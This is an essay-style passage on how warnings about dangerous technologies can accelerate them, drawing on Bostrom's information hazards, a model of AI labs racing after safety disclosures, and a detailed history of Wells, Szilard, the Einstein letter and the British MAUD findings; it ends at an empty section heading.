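# Warnings about a dangerous technology that accelerated its development

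## How a warning can speed up what it warns against

People who warn the public about a dangerous technology usually want others to prevent it, delay it or prepare for it. But a warning about a new weapon reaches governments and groups that would like to own one, as well as the officials who could ban it. Writers on security have blamed warnings for hastening work on several technologies, including germ weapons and advanced artificial intelligence. One of the oldest of these stories concerns H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel described atomic bombs, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who read it before conceiving of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

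A warning accelerates a dangerous technology if the technology arrives earlier, or someone pursues it on a larger scale, than would have happened without the warning. This is hard to establish because a weapon that appears after a warning may have appeared for other reasons, and there are no records of what would have happened otherwise.

### Information, data, ideas and attention

Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could do harm or help someone to do it. One example is a burglar learning where a family keeps its money and when the family will be out. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) bases a screening procedure for the RAND Corporation's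 biological research on this definition.

Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers only true information, which excludes a false report that an enemy is building a weapon, although such a report can frighten a government just as effectively. The term refers to a risk of harm, so a warning can be an information hazard even if it did no harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a plain summary of Bostrom's terms, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe.

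Bostrom divides information hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific technical information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, may be enough for a well-prepared developer to work out the rest. News that something is possible can have the same effect.

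A harmless example of that last point comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. In an announcement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company writes that it then set its AI agents to work on all the open problems, "inspired by these rumors" and by a jump in the performance of an internal model. The agents settled a question about the equations of fluid motion about 88 hours after the first agent started. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent almost a year on the problem with a collaborator, asked whether OpenAI's model had also had access to their drafts. The company told him that the model had not looked up user data, but when he asked again about training, he got no answer. If the drafts did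 play a part, OpenAI had help from the pair's data as well as from the rumours.

An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Bostrom notes that attackers have countless ways to do harm and would need a vast search to find the most effective one. Defenders search too, and Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on biological risks, think that researchers in the field probably outnumber the people who want to misuse it and are often better educated. When defenders focus their public discussion on the weak points that worry them most, they reveal what their search has found. Bostrom suggests that if officials talk mainly about defence against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The adversary learns where to look and that informed people take the matter seriously, without learning anything technical.

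A warning can speed up what it warns against even when it gives no technical details. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive networks to replace older encryption quickly, without saying what was wrong with it. The same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred which family of systems was probably weak by comparing the systems the agency told operators to look for with those it left off the list. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses, which "have always existed", in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Valsorda wrote his post for engineers who had to know what to replace, but anyone could read it.

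*Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, shows unnamed biosecurity experts disagreeing about how much it matters to draw attention to facts that are already public. One worries particularly about attention hazards, and notes that the possibility of an atomic bomb was once guarded as closely as its design. Another argues that an adversary able to exploit modern biology can also read the journals, while one without the skill could do little with the idea. A third says that stories of a plague brewed in a garage excite the wrong people, and that a sober account of the years of work, the expense and the likelihood of arrest would deter them.

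*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the harm from publicising an easily discovered fact depends on the expected attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, publicising it does little harm, since they know it already or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, most of them might never have discovered even an easy insight alone. That seems right about knowledge, but it leaves out priorities. A general staff can have read everything in print about anthrax and still have spent nothing on it. A warning that contains no facts new to them may still change which of the many options they know about gets the money.

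### Three routes to acceleration

A warning speeds up development most directly when someone who wants to do damage learns from it that a technology would help them, and tries to get it. They must believe that the warner knows the subject, that the technology suits their aims, and that they can obtain it. They are often wrong about the last point, and so may start a programme that they cannot finish.

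A ban can attract the same interest. Lewis and colleagues write that when governments renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan learned that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. They cover both cases in one sentence with a single citation each, which is thin support for claims about what foreign officers and terrorists were thinking. Inferring military value from a ban also requires believing that states forbid only what works. States may also give up weapons because they find them disgusting or never expected to use them, so signing a ban is weak evidence that a weapon works.

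A government with no wish to do harm may still build a weapon because it fears a rival. It hears that the weapon is possible, or that an enemy is working on it, and builds one so as not to face the enemy without it. Its leaders must believe that the rival can build the weapon and probably will, and that having their own would help. They can act on these beliefs whether or not the rival is really building one. Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom calls that fear reasonable given the information available when the project began, but unfounded.

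In business the frightening rival may be the warner. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works this out in a mathematical model of two AI laboratories. One of them finds verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous ability, and can publish a warning so that defenders take precautions. The other sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its planned pace or rush. It has learned that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier. It has also learned something about its competitor, because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, and an advanced competitor makes catching up more valuable. The gain from rushing is

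*v* − *c* − *h*,

where *v* is the commercial value of moving early, *c* the ordinary cost of doing so and *h* the extra risk cost once the danger is confirmed. In Ding's numerical example *v* is 10 if the warner has reached a technical milestone and 0 if it has not, while *c* and *h* are 3 each. Rushing then pays only if the competitor puts the chance that the warner has reached the milestone at 60% or more.

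The competitor must also think it can catch up. Otherwise, news of the lead discourages it. Laboratories with valuable leads have the most to lose from a chase, so they keep quiet more often, which gives a competitor reason to infer less progress from the warnings that do appear. In the model, a rational competitor could believe every word of a safety warning and still speed up, but the precautions often outweigh the extra haste.

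Some builders agree with the warning completely. They conclude that somebody will build the technology anyway, so a careful builder should get there first and make it safe. Of the ways a warning can speed up development, this one requires its reader to believe the most. For the plan to work, the technology must be coming whatever the builder does. The builder must be more careful than whoever would otherwise have led, and must stay ahead long enough to use some of the lead for safety work. The builder's entry must also not speed up everyone else by as much as the builder gains.

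It is easy to misjudge whether working faster will lengthen a lead over a rival. Bostrom raises this problem in a discussion of military research. Weapons may come in generations, and a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation beyond what its enemy has. Working faster then brings both sides to the more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the lead. This can happen without malice on anyone's part. Crawford and colleagues discuss attention hazards in which useful ideas and clever people lead to disaster, and they give fears about the pace of AI development and investment as the clearest example. They also describe a more ordinary case, in which a careful researcher mentions a line of work abandoned as too dangerous and an optimistic colleague takes it up.

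The same person can feel both fear and the hope of building safely, and both lead people to say "we must get there before they do". But a frightened government wants the lead so that it isn't left without the weapon, while a builder who hopes to make the technology safe wants to use the lead to decide how the technology enters the world, and has a reason to slow down once ahead.

### Four tests of cause and effect

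A plausible route is still only a way in which something could have happened. Four questions help to establish whether it did:

1. Did the builder meet the warning?
2. Did the builder meet it before deciding to build?
3. Did the builder act because of the danger that the warning described?
4. Did the builder act sooner, or on a larger scale, than otherwise?

Someone who builds a technology "because of the danger" may have taken any of the three routes. The danger may have attracted them, frightened them, or seemed to call for a more careful builder.

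In an invented case, a botanist publishes an article in March warning that an enemy could ruin a country's wheat with a cultivated fungus. The general in charge of army research in a neighbouring state reads it in April and files it. In September he approves a laboratory for fungal weapons, with seven scientists, to open the following spring. A journalist who finds the clipping in the general's file can report that he read the warning before approving the laboratory. That is an excellent story, but the journalist has answered only the easy questions of whether and when the general read the warning.

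A historian reads the rest of the file. According to the September minutes, the general wanted the laboratory because an agricultural station was closing and the treasury would pay any department that took on its staff, who happened to know about fungi. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the enemy's wheat or the army's own. The file also holds a proposal from the year before, never approved, for a laboratory with the same seven scientists and the same opening date, which was when the station would release them. The danger described in the article was not why the general acted, and it did not make the laboratory open any earlier or any larger.

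A warning can also give someone a motive to build a technology without making it arrive sooner. Even if the article had terrified the general, the army would still have had to wait for the seven scientists. A warning may also seem to have sped up development when both had the same cause. Experts tend to warn about a technology when a discovery has just brought it closer, and that discovery alone may prompt others to start building it.

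Ding insists on comparing what developers do after a warning with what they already planned. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Soon afterwards OpenAI widened a programme that gave selected users access to its own cybersecurity tools. The programme had been running since February, and giving defenders wider access is not the same as pushing for more capable models, so the timing is consistent with a race but doesn't prove there was one. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

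### Recollection and selection

Suppose the general writes a memoir thirty years later and says that the botanist's article started everything. The general may sincerely believe this, because people who know how events turned out will remember the article that foretold them and forget the dozens that foretold something else. Builders also have reasons to prefer such an account. Fear of an enemy is a more respectable motive than ambition or a spare budget, and a founder who took a famous warning to heart sounds more thoughtful than one who saw a market.

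Letters, minutes and budgets from before the outcome are better evidence than accounts written afterwards, but they can be slanted too. A scientist who wants money from a minister may stress a foreign threat because ministers pay for protection against one. Even a prompt and apparently frank account can leave it unclear what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI described its mathematical effort only three days after the agents had finished, and still gave two causes for it, the rumours and the better model. The model was so much stronger that OpenAI might have tried the same problems a month later without any rumours.

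Looking only at warnings that were followed by a race can make warnings seem to cause races even when they don't. Imagine 200 dangerous technologies, otherwise alike, with public warnings about 100 of them. A race follows in ten of the cases with a warning and in ten of the cases without, so the warnings made no difference. A writer who looks for warnings followed by races will still find ten examples. The other 90 warnings, after which little happened, make poor anecdotes, and hardly anyone counts the ten races that began without a warning.

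Some missing cases would also point the other way. A secret programme that began with a newspaper article may never come to light. Some dangerous discoveries produce no public warning, and if Ding's model is right about who keeps quiet, these discoveries come disproportionately from the laboratories whose warnings would have given a rival the most reason to hurry.

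## H. G. Wells's atomic bombs and Leo Szilard's chain reaction

The story of Wells and Szilard is easier to check than most because Szilard, whom the warning supposedly influenced, left an account of what he read and what he thought of it, along with patents and letters from the time. The account is a recollection recorded around 1960, however, and it differs slightly from the story others have based on it.

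### The World Set Free

Wells (1914) took the physics in *The World Set Free* from *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) by Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford. Wells dedicated the novel to Soddy's book and acknowledged that he owed long passages to its eleventh chapter. Early in the story, a professor shows an Edinburgh audience a bottle of about a pint of uranium oxide and tells them that the uranium in it contains at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Nobody knows how to release the energy faster until 1933, when a scientist named Holsten finds a way.

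In Wells's novel, atomic engines go on sale in 1953 and ruin the old economy within a few years. Coal miners lose their work, and gold, which the engines give off as waste, loses its value. War follows in 1956. Airmen drop spheres of a fictional element, Carolinum, which they set off by biting through a stud to let in the air. The bombs burrow into the ground and keep erupting like small volcanoes, giving out half their energy in the first seventeen days, half of what remains in the next seventeen, and so on. By the spring of 1959, fires are burning in nearly two hundred places and most of the world's capitals are in flames.

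The surviving rulers then meet above Lake Maggiore and found a world government, and atomic energy frees most people from drudgery. In a 1921 preface, Wells wrote that the book's main thesis was that science had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that trying to keep them might destroy the human race. He was warning about atomic energy in a world of rival states, and thought it would be a blessing under a better government. A reader who believed the whole book would have had as much reason to look for atomic energy as to fear it.

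Wells's discoverer, Holsten, is frightened by what he has found and worries about publishing it. He wonders whether a secret association of wise men should keep it until the world is ready. But he decides that if he burned his papers, somebody else would do the same work within twenty years, so he goes ahead. People who build a technology despite agreeing with warnings about it often reason the same way.

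### What Szilard remembered

In the popular story, the novel gave Szilard the idea of the chain reaction, or at least helped him reach it. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Listening to the Dolphins*, he read it around 1933, while he and the physicist Enrico Fermi were theorising about the chain reaction, and it informed his thinking. That account is wrong about Fermi, who began discussing chain reactions with Szilard only in 1939. The best-known version, in which Szilard steps off a London kerb and sees the future, is in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986).

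In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) says he read the novel in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him greatly, but he regarded it as fiction, and it "didn't start me thinking whether or not such things could in fact happen". He had not yet worked in nuclear physics. In memoir notes dated 1960, he also wrote that it had not occurred to him that the prophecy might come true.

By September 1933 Szilard was a refugee in London. On 11 September Rutherford, by then Britain's leading nuclear physicist, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science at Leicester. *Nature* summarised his warning that hopes of getting power from transforming atoms were "the merest moonshine". Rutherford may have been more careful. *Between science and science fiction*, a July 2026 journal article by Korenič Tratnik, quotes a newspaper report in which he limited the remark to the means and knowledge then available.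 But according to a biography of Rutherford, he added that scientists would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers and thought it over as he walked. As he crossed Southampton Row after waiting at a red light, it struck him that an element that emitted two neutrons for every one it absorbed could keep a nuclear reaction going by itself. By his own account, he started thinking about the problem because a famous scientist had dismissed atomic power as nonsense, not because he had read a vivid novel about atomic war.

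In Szilard's fuller recollection, he does not think of bombs as he crosses the road. The mention of bombs comes from his 1960 notes, where he compressed the episode and wrote that he had seen how one might release energy on an industrial scale "and construct atomic bombs". Rhodes combined the two passages into one quotation, which brings the scene closer to Wells than the fuller recollection does.

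There is also evidence that Wells's novel influenced Szilard, some of it from Szilard himself. In 1933 he was tempted to become a biologist, and the physiologist A. V. Hill had offered to find him a teaching post. "Now I must tell you why I did not make this switch", Szilard says, and he immediately turns to Wells, which suggests he thought the book was relevant. By the end of the explanation, though, he gives two other reasons, his idea of a chain reaction and the discovery by Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie that ordinary elements could be made radioactive, which together made physics too exciting to leave.

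Szilard also recalls a conversation in Berlin in 1932 with Otto Mandl, the timber merchant who had brought Wells's books to German readers. Mandl believed that people needed danger and heroism, and would go on fighting wars until they had some enterprise on the scale of leaving the Earth. Szilard was not sure he agreed, but replied that if he ever did, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system. When Szilard's wife later showed this passage to Mandl's wife, the pianist Lili Kraus, Kraus said that every word was true. Szilard could therefore already treat atomic energy as something a physicist might work towards in the year he read the novel, which does not fit well with his remark that he regarded the book as fiction.

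Szilard adds that he thought no more about Mandl or Wells's book "until" he found himself in London at the time of Rutherford's speech. The "until" suggests that the speech reminded him of the novel. If so, Wells may have helped by giving him a picture of what Rutherford was dismissing, and this may be why he kept thinking about a remark that other readers passed over. This is a much smaller claim than the popular one. Korenič Tratnik similarly concludes that Wells seems to have shaped Szilard's sense of the political and social consequences of atomic energy, not his technical idea.

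On 17 March 1934, five days after his first patent application on the subject, Szilard sent a copy of the novel to Sir Hugo Hirst, head of the British General Electric Company. In his letter, he recommended the opening of the first chapter, where Holsten makes his discovery, and called the rest of the book, which includes the atomic war, rather boring. All this was moonshine, he wrote, but writers might prove better than scientists at forecasting the industrial uses of the new physics. The letter is the earliest surviving evidence that Szilard had the novel in mind, and in it he used the novel to promote atomic power. He may only have been tactful, since Hirst was a businessman who might pay for research.

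Szilard also misremembered dates in ways that made the story neater. In *Reminiscences* he says that artificial radioactivity was discovered in 1933, as the novel had foretold, but the Joliot-Curies announced it in January 1934. In the 1960 notes he gives 1933 as the year the novel came out. Some of the coincidences are real, however. Wells did set Holsten's discovery in 1933 and give him rooms in Bloomsbury, the part of London where Szilard stopped for the traffic light.

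### One neutron in, two out

The nucleus at the centre of an atom has a positive electric charge and repels other nuclei, so it is hard to hit with one. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter without being repelled. James Chadwick identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, and by the following year physicists could think of it as a tool for reaching the nucleus.

Suppose a nucleus of some element releases energy and two neutrons whenever it absorbs one neutron. The two neutrons enter two more nuclei and produce four, and the four produce eight. There are 1,024 neutrons after ten steps and about 1.2 million billion billion after eighty, which is roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In a uranium bomb each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so eighty steps take less than a millionth of a second.

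In a lump of material, some neutrons escape through the surface and impurities absorb others. Whether the chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next step. After *n* steps, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ neutrons. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, fifty steps leave about 5 if *k* is 0.9 and about 117,000 if *k* is 1.1. If *k* is exactly 1, the number stays at 1,000 and the material gives off heat steadily, as in a reactor. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so the reaction dies out below a certain size and grows above it. Szilard believed that his 1934 patent application was the first to develop this idea of a critical mass.

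The bombs in Wells's novel work by a process faintly similar to Szilard's chain reaction. A substance called the inducive makes the outer layer of Carolinum radioactive, and that layer releases more of the inducive, which acts on the next layer. The reaction sustains itself, but it involves no neutrons, doubling or critical size. Szilard never mentions this passage, and he could have taken the idea from chemistry, where chain reactions were already known.

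### The patent of 1934

Szilard filed his first application on 12 March 1934, added to the work that summer and completed the specification in April 1935. Two patents came out of it, both with the title *Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements*. One concerned the production of radioactive elements with neutrons. The other concerned chain reactions, and its main example used carbon and beryllium:

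¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + ¹n

⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ²n

Here ¹n is a single neutron and ²n is a pair of neutrons bound together. A carbon nucleus absorbs a pair and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs that neutron and releases a pair, which goes back to the carbon. Each cycle starts and ends with one pair, so even in theory the chain would continue without growing. It would not actually run, because two neutrons do not stay together.

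Szilard also suggested a reaction that would double:

⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ¹n + ¹n

This reaction uses up about 1.67 million electronvolts each time, whereas splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million. The reaction would not replace the energy that each neutron had to bring to it, so the chain would soon stop. Szilard's mistake was understandable, because the published mass of helium was wrong. On those figures, beryllium looked heavy enough to release energy by breaking into two helium nuclei and a neutron. He wondered why it did not fall apart by itself, and guessed that it had to be "tickled" by a neutron. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error.

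The rest of the specification is more practical, describing how to produce neutrons, aim them at the reacting material, draw off the heat and drive a turbine with it. Szilard still had no material that would work. He came closer to identifying one in an early application, which described chains that used only single neutrons and named uranium and thorium as examples of elements unstable enough to release energy by breaking up. But he picked them because they are radioactive, which does not show that a neutron will split them. Nobody knew that a nucleus could split in two until the end of 1938, although Korenič Tratnik describes Szilard's application as a patent on nuclear fission.

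In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that Szilard had in effect patented a hypothetical idea. If some process took in one neutron and gave out more than one, it could sustain a chain reaction that released a great deal of energy. In 1934 there was no experimental evidence that such a process existed. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. He thinks the physicists who ignored Szilard were being reasonable, because the good idea came mixed with many wrong ones.

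A critic who knows the patents well defended Szilard in a public exchange with Wellerstein. He pointed out that Rutherford himself had proposed clusters of neutrons in 1920, and that inventors write patents as broadly as they can. He also noted that Szilard named beryllium, bromine and uranium as likely candidates and was right about uranium. He quoted Szilard's line that if the material is thicker than a critical value "I can produce an explosion", which he took to describe a bomb. Wellerstein replied that the critic was using hindsight to pick out the correct parts, and that Szilard had been right about uranium for the wrong reason.

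The two partly answer different questions. Judging by the quoted line, Szilard plainly had an explosion in mind, but an engineer who stole the patent in 1936 could not have built anything with it. In Bostrom's terms, the patent held an idea hazard and almost no data hazard. Wells had already published the general idea of an atomic explosive in 1914.

### Wells and the decision to keep it secret

Szilard himself credits the novel with one definite effect, which was to make him want to keep the chain-reaction patent secret. He knew what such a reaction would mean, he says, "because I had read H. G. Wells". Under British law at the time, an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty without payment. The authorities sealed it in 1936 and did not publish it until 28 September 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

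Wells's discoverer, Holsten, considers secrecy for an evening and gives it up as useless. Szilard went to some trouble to arrange it, although he had far less to hide.

The records confirm the assignment and the sealing, but only Szilard's recollection connects them with Wells. In a 1957 letter he wrote that he had wanted secrecy because he was convinced that a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and the passage printed in *Reminiscences* does not mention the novel. The two explanations are compatible, since the novel is about such explosions. His letter to Hirst also shows that he had been rereading the novel, or at least leafing through it, in the week of the first application.

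Wellerstein sees a second purpose in the secrecy. He told Grace that a secret patent had to pass through military channels, where technical and security officials would examine it closely, and that Szilard hoped they would be interested enough to pay for research. On this reading, Szilard was hiding the idea from the public while offering it to the navy. He may not have seen a conflict, since someone who expects a terrible weapon may want his own side to have it first. The British accepted the patent and kept it secret, but funded no research.

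### Did the novel speed up the bomb?

Szilard read Wells's warning in 1932, before he thought of a chain reaction and applied to patent it. Popular accounts get this order right but usually don't go further.

Neither fear of atomic bombs nor attraction to them led Szilard to look for the chain reaction. He says that he regarded Wells's book as fiction and that Rutherford's remark prompted his search. He also says that he kept the patent secret because of the danger, but this was a precaution that would tend to slow other people down.

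The claim that the novel made the bomb arrive sooner is weaker still. Szilard made almost no progress with his idea for five years after the walk in London. He told the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett about it but could not interest them. Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though a Russian might get the money from his government. Szilard wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for it, but Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. By the end of 1938 Szilard had ruled out indium, his latest candidate, and given up. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

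At almost the same moment, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons broke uranium into much lighter elements. Their work did not draw on the sealed patent. When Szilard heard the news in January 1939, he saw that the fragments should give off neutrons, and everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". He cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn at Columbia University, detected the neutrons on 3 March.

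The best case for acceleration is that Szilard's years of thinking about chain reactions had prepared him for the discovery of fission. Wellerstein told Grace that nobody was better placed to see what it might mean. But others saw it within weeks. Fermi had the same thought while Szilard was in bed with a fever, and Joliot's group in Paris reported detecting neutrons from fission on 18 March, four weeks before Szilard and Zinn's paper appeared. If Szilard had never read Wells, or had gone into biology, physicists would still have known by the spring of 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. His preparation may have mattered more for what he did next, when he urged other physicists not to publish and helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt.

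History could have gone differently if Weizmann had found the £2,000. Wellerstein's critic thinks that Szilard would have discovered the neutrons from fission years early if he had tested uranium, because, unlike the experts working on uranium, he was looking for neutrons. Wellerstein doubts this, since Szilard was better at ideas than at experiments and planned to start with elements far from uranium. If the critic is right, a government might have started work on a bomb in the mid-1930s. Even then, that work would have been due mostly to Rutherford's speech and only slightly to the novel.

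Szilard mentioned Wells again when he recalled the day in December 1942 when the first reactor ran in Chicago. In a recollection that the American Institute of Physics has put online, he says that he shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down as a black one in human history. He explains that he knew the dangers because he had read *The World Set Free*. He had gone on anyway because the Germans had the knowledge and the people to build a bomb, and could have forced the Allies to surrender if they got it first. Wells had taught him what such a weapon could do, but he helped build it because he feared Germany, as did colleagues who give no sign of having been influenced by the novel.

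## The warning to Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb

When Szilard detected the neutrons from fission in March 1939, he had been expecting war with Germany for months and feared that Germany would build atomic bombs. That summer he and a few friends warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Albert Einstein signed. Fear of a German bomb sped up the American one, but the letter itself probably achieved little, even though it became the standard example of a warning that produced a weapon. The argument that persuaded American officials reached them two years later from Britain, where two other refugees had written their own warning.

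### A letter about uranium

In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a typescript of his recollections, Szilard describes how the letter began as an attempt to keep uranium away from Germany. In early July 1939, his calculations suggested that a chain reaction in uranium and graphite was very promising. He and Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton, began to worry that the Germans might get the uranium ore that the Belgians had in the Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove out to Long Island to see him. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he quickly saw the implications and agreed to write to a Belgian minister he knew.

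Szilard was uneasy about this plan and asked around. An acquaintance sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him that government departments would be no use and offered to deliver a letter to the president in person. Szilard went back to Long Island, and this time the physicist Edward Teller drove him. Afterwards he sent Einstein a short draft and a long one, because nobody knew how much the president would read about uranium. Einstein signed the long one. In about a month, a plan to keep uranium ore from Germany had become a request to speed up research in the United States.

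In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939), dated 2 August, Einstein tells Roosevelt that physicists will almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He calls bombs "conceivable—though much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggests that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, look for a supply of uranium ore and help find money for the university laboratories, partly from private donors.

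Einstein mentions Germany only in the last paragraph of his letter. He understands that it has stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He suggests this may be because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, belongs to the Berlin institute where scientists are repeating some of the American work. He does not claim that Germany is building a bomb or propose that the United States should build one. People who describe the letter as a call for the Manhattan Project are interpreting it in light of what happened later.

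Sachs had the letter by mid-August, but war broke out in Europe and he could not see Roosevelt until 11 October. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, Ruzza's essay on how the story might have gone differently, recounts that Szilard and Einstein also tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a messenger, unaware that Hermann Göring had decorated him the year before. They gave up when he broadcast an isolationist speech. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Sachs gave Roosevelt his own summary instead of the letter, and began with nuclear power and medicine. Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that the matter required action. If he did say this, he took the message as a warning about Germany, although only one paragraph of Einstein's letter was about Germany.

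### The committee and its $6,000

Roosevelt responded by forming a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer from the Army and one from the Navy. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended its first meeting on 21 October. They wanted only the government's approval, so that they could raise money privately, but funding came up by accident when Teller passed on the opinion of an absent colleague. Szilard said that he needed about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that would follow.

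Colonel Adamson, representing the Army, lectured them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars, not weapons. Wigner replied that he had always thought weapons were what cost the money, and that if the colonel was right, perhaps somebody should look again at the Army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, Smyth notes that the committee's members already named an atomic bomb as a possibility when they reported on 1 November. But Briggs did not allocate the $6,000 until February 1940, according to the Department of Energy. This first grant was about three millionths of the project's eventual cost of about $2 billion. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in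 natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on his graphite design and told the government, through Einstein, that he would publish it unless officials took an interest. This got him another meeting. Later that year Briggs appointed the physicists to a technical subcommittee, then dissolved it at its first meeting because he feared that if the work failed, Congress would ask why the government had spent half a million dollars on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens. Szilard says this stopped the work for six months. Columbia University received a $40,000 contract that autumn.

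According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee's work sped up in April 1940, when the Americans discovered that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had begun a large programme of uranium research. Szilard's account of the rest of that year suggests that the effect of this news soon faded.

### The warning from Birmingham

Wellerstein (2014) argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* that the bomb might have arrived at about the same time if nobody had written the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, so he might have set up a committee anyway. The committee was also not on course to produce a bomb. By early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to come soon, and it had failed to persuade the officials in charge of wartime science that one was worth attempting. In Wellerstein's view, the push came from Britain's MAUD Committee, which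 judged the bomb much easier to build. The physicist Mark Oliphant took its findings to the United States, where Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, acted on them.

The American committee was still at work. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, a review for the National Academy of Sciences, recommended a much more intense effort over the next six months, and noted that Briggs wanted the same. However, most of the effort was going into something other than a bomb. Fermi and Szilard were trying to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, which contains only about 0.7% of the light isotope uranium-235, using graphite to slow the neutrons. Such an arrangement weighs many tons and is much better at producing heat than explosions. Its weight fits Einstein's guess that a bomb might have to travel by boat.

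In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, considered what would happen if someone separated out uranium-235. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) concluded that any piece larger than about a pound would explode, and that a bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. The one-pound estimate was far too low, and the MAUD Committee, which the British government set up to examine the idea, later based its design on about 25 pounds. The error made a bomb look easier to build than it was, just as officials were deciding whether to investigate it.

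Frisch and Peierls also wrote a warning, which was more explicit than Einstein's. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the same idea, but all the theoretical data were in print, so they considered it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing the weapon, in a plant too small to attract attention. They argued that no shelter would protect people against it and that the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. They therefore wanted Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack anyone. They thought Britain might not want to use the bomb, because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians.

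Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls realized that their warning was itself dangerous. They thought that perhaps nobody in Germany had yet seen that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb possible, and that a rumour about it might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". They asked for secrecy, and the memorandum went to a small number of British officials and scientists.

The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but by the summer of 1941 its members were convinced that a bomb could be built. They proposed a plant costing about £5 million that could make three bombs a month, each equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, with the material for the first ready by the end of 1943. They mentioned Germany's efforts to obtain heavy water, which can slow neutrons in a reactor, and said that their own approach would occur to any capable physicist. But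 they also expected the bomb to bring "decisive results in the war". Even if the war ended first, they wrote, the effort would not be wasted, because no nation would risk being caught without such a weapon. Frisch and Peierls had asked for a bomb to deter a German one, but a year later the committee wanted one whether or not Germany had its own.

### How the British findings reached Roosevelt

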